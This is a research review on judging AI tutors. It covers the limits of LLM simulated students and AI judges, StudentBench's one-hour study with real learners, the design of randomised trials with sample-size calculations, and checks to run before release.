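A sensitivity test shows that the student model affects the tutor's actions, but a tutor can pass it without teaching any better. In *ExplainRoute*, neither the teaching assistants nor the AI judge found a reliable advantage for an adaptive tutor over tutors with a fixed strategy. A separate experiment is needed to test whether the effect improves teaching.

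### Simulated and real students

Simulated students let researchers study what happens after a tutor's reply, but only if they respond as real students would. Researchers have often assumed that they do. Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, cite a review in which almost half the simulated-student studies from 2010 to 2019 offered no formal validation.

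Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones on Eedi. They gave a model each conversation up to a point, had it write the student's next message, and compared this with what the student had written. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same error only 2 percent of the time. Small models trained on real dialogues did so 5 to 8 percent of the time. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation, GPT-4.1 matched the error only 19 percent of the time.

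Matching the exact error is a harsh standard, because a real student might not make the same error twice. But the untrained models also gave more correct answers than real students did, and one version of GPT-4.1 averaged 11 words per message, while students averaged 4.

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks from ten students who talked through chemistry problems as they solved them. They asked GPT-4.1 to continue each student's thinking as a novice would. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model responded with an orderly solution to the whole problem.

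The researchers also had GPT-4.1 estimate the chance that the student would get the next step right. Its estimates averaged 69 percent when it was given only the student's last remark, and 83 percent when it was also given the problem and the student's earlier work. The students got about 36 percent of the steps right. The estimates barely distinguished the steps students would get right from the ones they would get wrong, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.57 in the two conditions. The model overestimated less when asked for a yes or no answer. The study covered ten students, one subject and deliberately simple prompts, so a better prompt or a newer model might do better.

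Errors this large could easily lead a developer to conclude that students need less help than they do, for example if simulated beginners answer a tutor's question 83 percent of the time and real beginners can answer it only 36 percent.

*AdaTutor* notes that simulated students can also drop a misconception after feedback that never addressed it. Suppose a developer instructs a simulated student to believe that the 3 in 3(2x + 4) multiplies only the 2x. The tutor says to check the subtraction, and the student then writes 6x + 12. The tutor gets credit for teaching the distributive law even though it never mentioned it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) therefore tests whether simulated students hold on to a misconception and change it in a believable way. A developer can run a basic version of this test by giving the same simulated student relevant and irrelevant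 feedback, and rejecting the student if both work equally well.

*PEARL* (2026) describes another check, in which evaluators see a real student's reply beside a simulated one and guess which is real. If they can't tell, the simulated student sounds realistic, but it might still respond to teaching quite differently from a real student.

The scoring rule also affects the results. In *MisconceptDialogue*, the simulated student attempted a new problem after each session. For the same dialogues, the success rate was 42 percent when answers had to match the expected text exactly and 81 percent when an AI judge calibrated against people marked them. Two tutors can therefore be compared only if both were scored in the same way.

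The results are hardest to trust when related models play the tutor, the student and the judge. The student may respond correctly to a vague hint because it was trained on much the same text as the tutor, and the judge may give higher scores to its own family's style. Tutors do have recognizable styles. In the 2025 competition, the best program almost perfectly identified which of nine tutors had written a reply, with a macro F1 of 97. Adak and colleagues recommend testing across model families and checking the results with people. A developer could use a student and a judge from two families other than the tutor's, then repeat the test with models from two more families. If changing the judge changes which tutor scores better, the result depends more on the judge than on the tutors.

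### One hour with real students

Real learning can be measured in less than a year. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 2,383 people over two months. Each participant took a practice test for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and then had an hour with one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor, or watched unrelated videos. They then took a second test without help, and the tutors never saw its questions.

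Participants with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more (roughly 0.38 SD) than those who watched videos, and 0.6 points less than those with human tutors (90 percent confidence interval, 2.2 points less to 1.0 points more). AI and human tutors were therefore about equally effective on the test as a whole, but the estimate for the verbal section alone was too uncertain to tell.

The researchers also had expert tutors compare the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and counted recommended teaching moves in the conversations. Some models that did poorly on these measures still produced gains similar to those from a human tutor. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that faster replies helped. In mathematics, students sent more messages to tutors that replied faster, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those students gained more. These are only correlations,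 and they did not hold in the verbal section.

This is a reason not to rely on ratings of teaching quality, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Each AI tutor had only about 170 sessions, so two tutors would have to differ by about 0.2 SD for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. A modest link between ratings and learning could easily have gone unnoticed.

The study also had no group that spent the hour only on practice problems, so it can't show how much the conversation added. The second test came right after the session, so the study did not measure retention.

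### A sample trial

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an algebra tutor teaches seventh-graders more than ordinary practice software does. A good trial might work like this:

- The comparison group gets the same problems, the same rule for moving on and the same amount of time. It has prepared hints and worked solutions but no chat, so the trial measures what the conversation adds.
- A lottery assigns students before anyone logs in. The analysis counts all of them in their assigned groups, including those who never send the tutor a message.
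- Teachers who haven't seen the tutor's problems write the test. Students take it on paper, and the markers don't know who was in which group.
- Students take one version at the end of the unit and another two months later.
- Some questions test transfer, such as finding the missing number in 6x + 12 = 3(2x + ?).
- The software records minutes of use, messages, attempts made before asking for help, and which version of the model replied.
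- The researchers report results separately for the third of students with the lowest scores on a test before the trial.

The comparison group is the most debatable choice. A school that has no practice software would care more about how the tutor compares with its usual lessons, and could add a third group that receives only those lessons. The logs help explain a disappointing result. If the tutor had no effect and the median student sent it two messages, the developer needs to get students to use it more, and the trial provides little evidence about the tutor's explanations.

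The researchers should also announce beforehand which single result will decide whether the tutor worked. Two test dates, two kinds of question and three groups of students give 12 results to choose from. If the tutor made no difference and the results were independent, there would still be a 46 percent chance that at least one would be statistically significant.

### How many students a trial needs

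A trial also has to be large enough to detect a realistic effect. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With n students in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/n) SD. The estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true effect, d, has to be a further 0.84 standard errors larger, so:

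- d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7/d²

| True effect | Students per group | Classes of 25 per group, if whole classes are assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 SD | 36 | 7 |
| 0.40 SD | 98 | 18 |
| 0.15 SD | 700 | 130 |
| 0.07 SD | 3,200 | 590 |

The first row is the median effect that Kulik and Fletcher found for older tutors. The last two rows are closer to the effects language-model tutors have had in schools when the comparison students also got practice. When the effect is half as large, a study needs four times as many students to detect it.

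The numbers in the third column are larger because students in a class share a teacher and tend to get similar scores. If 15 percent of the variation in scores is between classes, a trial that assigns whole classes of 25 needs 1 + 24 × 0.15, or 4.6, times as many students as one that assigns students individually. Individual assignment avoids this increase, but friends in different groups may share the tutor.

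Testing students before the trial and adjusting for their scores can greatly reduce the number of students needed. If those scores correlate at 0.7 with the final scores and students are assigned individually, the adjustment roughly halves the number, to about 360 per group for detecting an effect of 0.15 SD. Absences increase the number needed at the start. If a fifth of students miss the delayed test, a trial that needs 700 per group has to start with 875.

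A trial needs about 2,100 students per group to detect an effect of 0.15 SD among the weakest third alone, so that each group has 700 students in that third. Researchers running smaller trials can still report results for weaker students, but they shouldn't treat a non-significant result as evidence that the tutor doesn't help those students.

By the same formula, the 770-student trial in Taipei had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD before adjusting for earlier scores. It did find one, but trials with low power tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because smaller estimates would not have been significant.

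### What to check before release

A developer will probably have replaced the model by the time a year-long trial ends. Northcutt and colleagues give this as a reason for testing only immediate learning. But developers can still get some evidence without running a full trial.

Some checks take only days. The developer can run the tutor on several hundred problems to look for mathematical errors, and have simulated students plead for the answer to see how easily the tutor gives in. The tests that change the student and keep the question fixed are also this quick. Simulated students from several model families are useful for finding failures, such as a tutor that keeps questioning someone who is completely lost, but much less useful for deciding which of two decent tutors teaches better. Macina and colleagues likewise present their benchmark as a way to choose and compare models, not as a replacement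 for studies of learning.

Before relying on an AI judge, the developer should have teachers grade a couple of hundred of the tutor's replies without seeing the judge's scores. The sample should include replies to students in the tutor's intended age group, including some who are badly stuck and need an explanation instead of another hint.

The next step is to test the tutor with real students. A pilot with 50 students in each group and a test the next day has a margin of error of about 0.4 SD. It can reveal a disastrous result or show that students don't use the tutor, but it can't show that the tutor works. A study as large and as long as *StudentBench*, preferably with a practice-only group, could show that within a few months.

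The developer can gather the slower evidence during the release. If a lottery decides which schools get the tutor in September and which get it the following year, the waiting schools form a comparison group. The tutor can also start each session with one question about a topic from several weeks earlier, which the student answers without help. When a new model arrives, the developer can keep a randomly chosen group of students on the old one and compare the two groups' answers to these questions. With about 3,200 students on each version, this comparison would probably detect a difference of 3.5 percentage points, such as 50 versus 53.5 percent correct.
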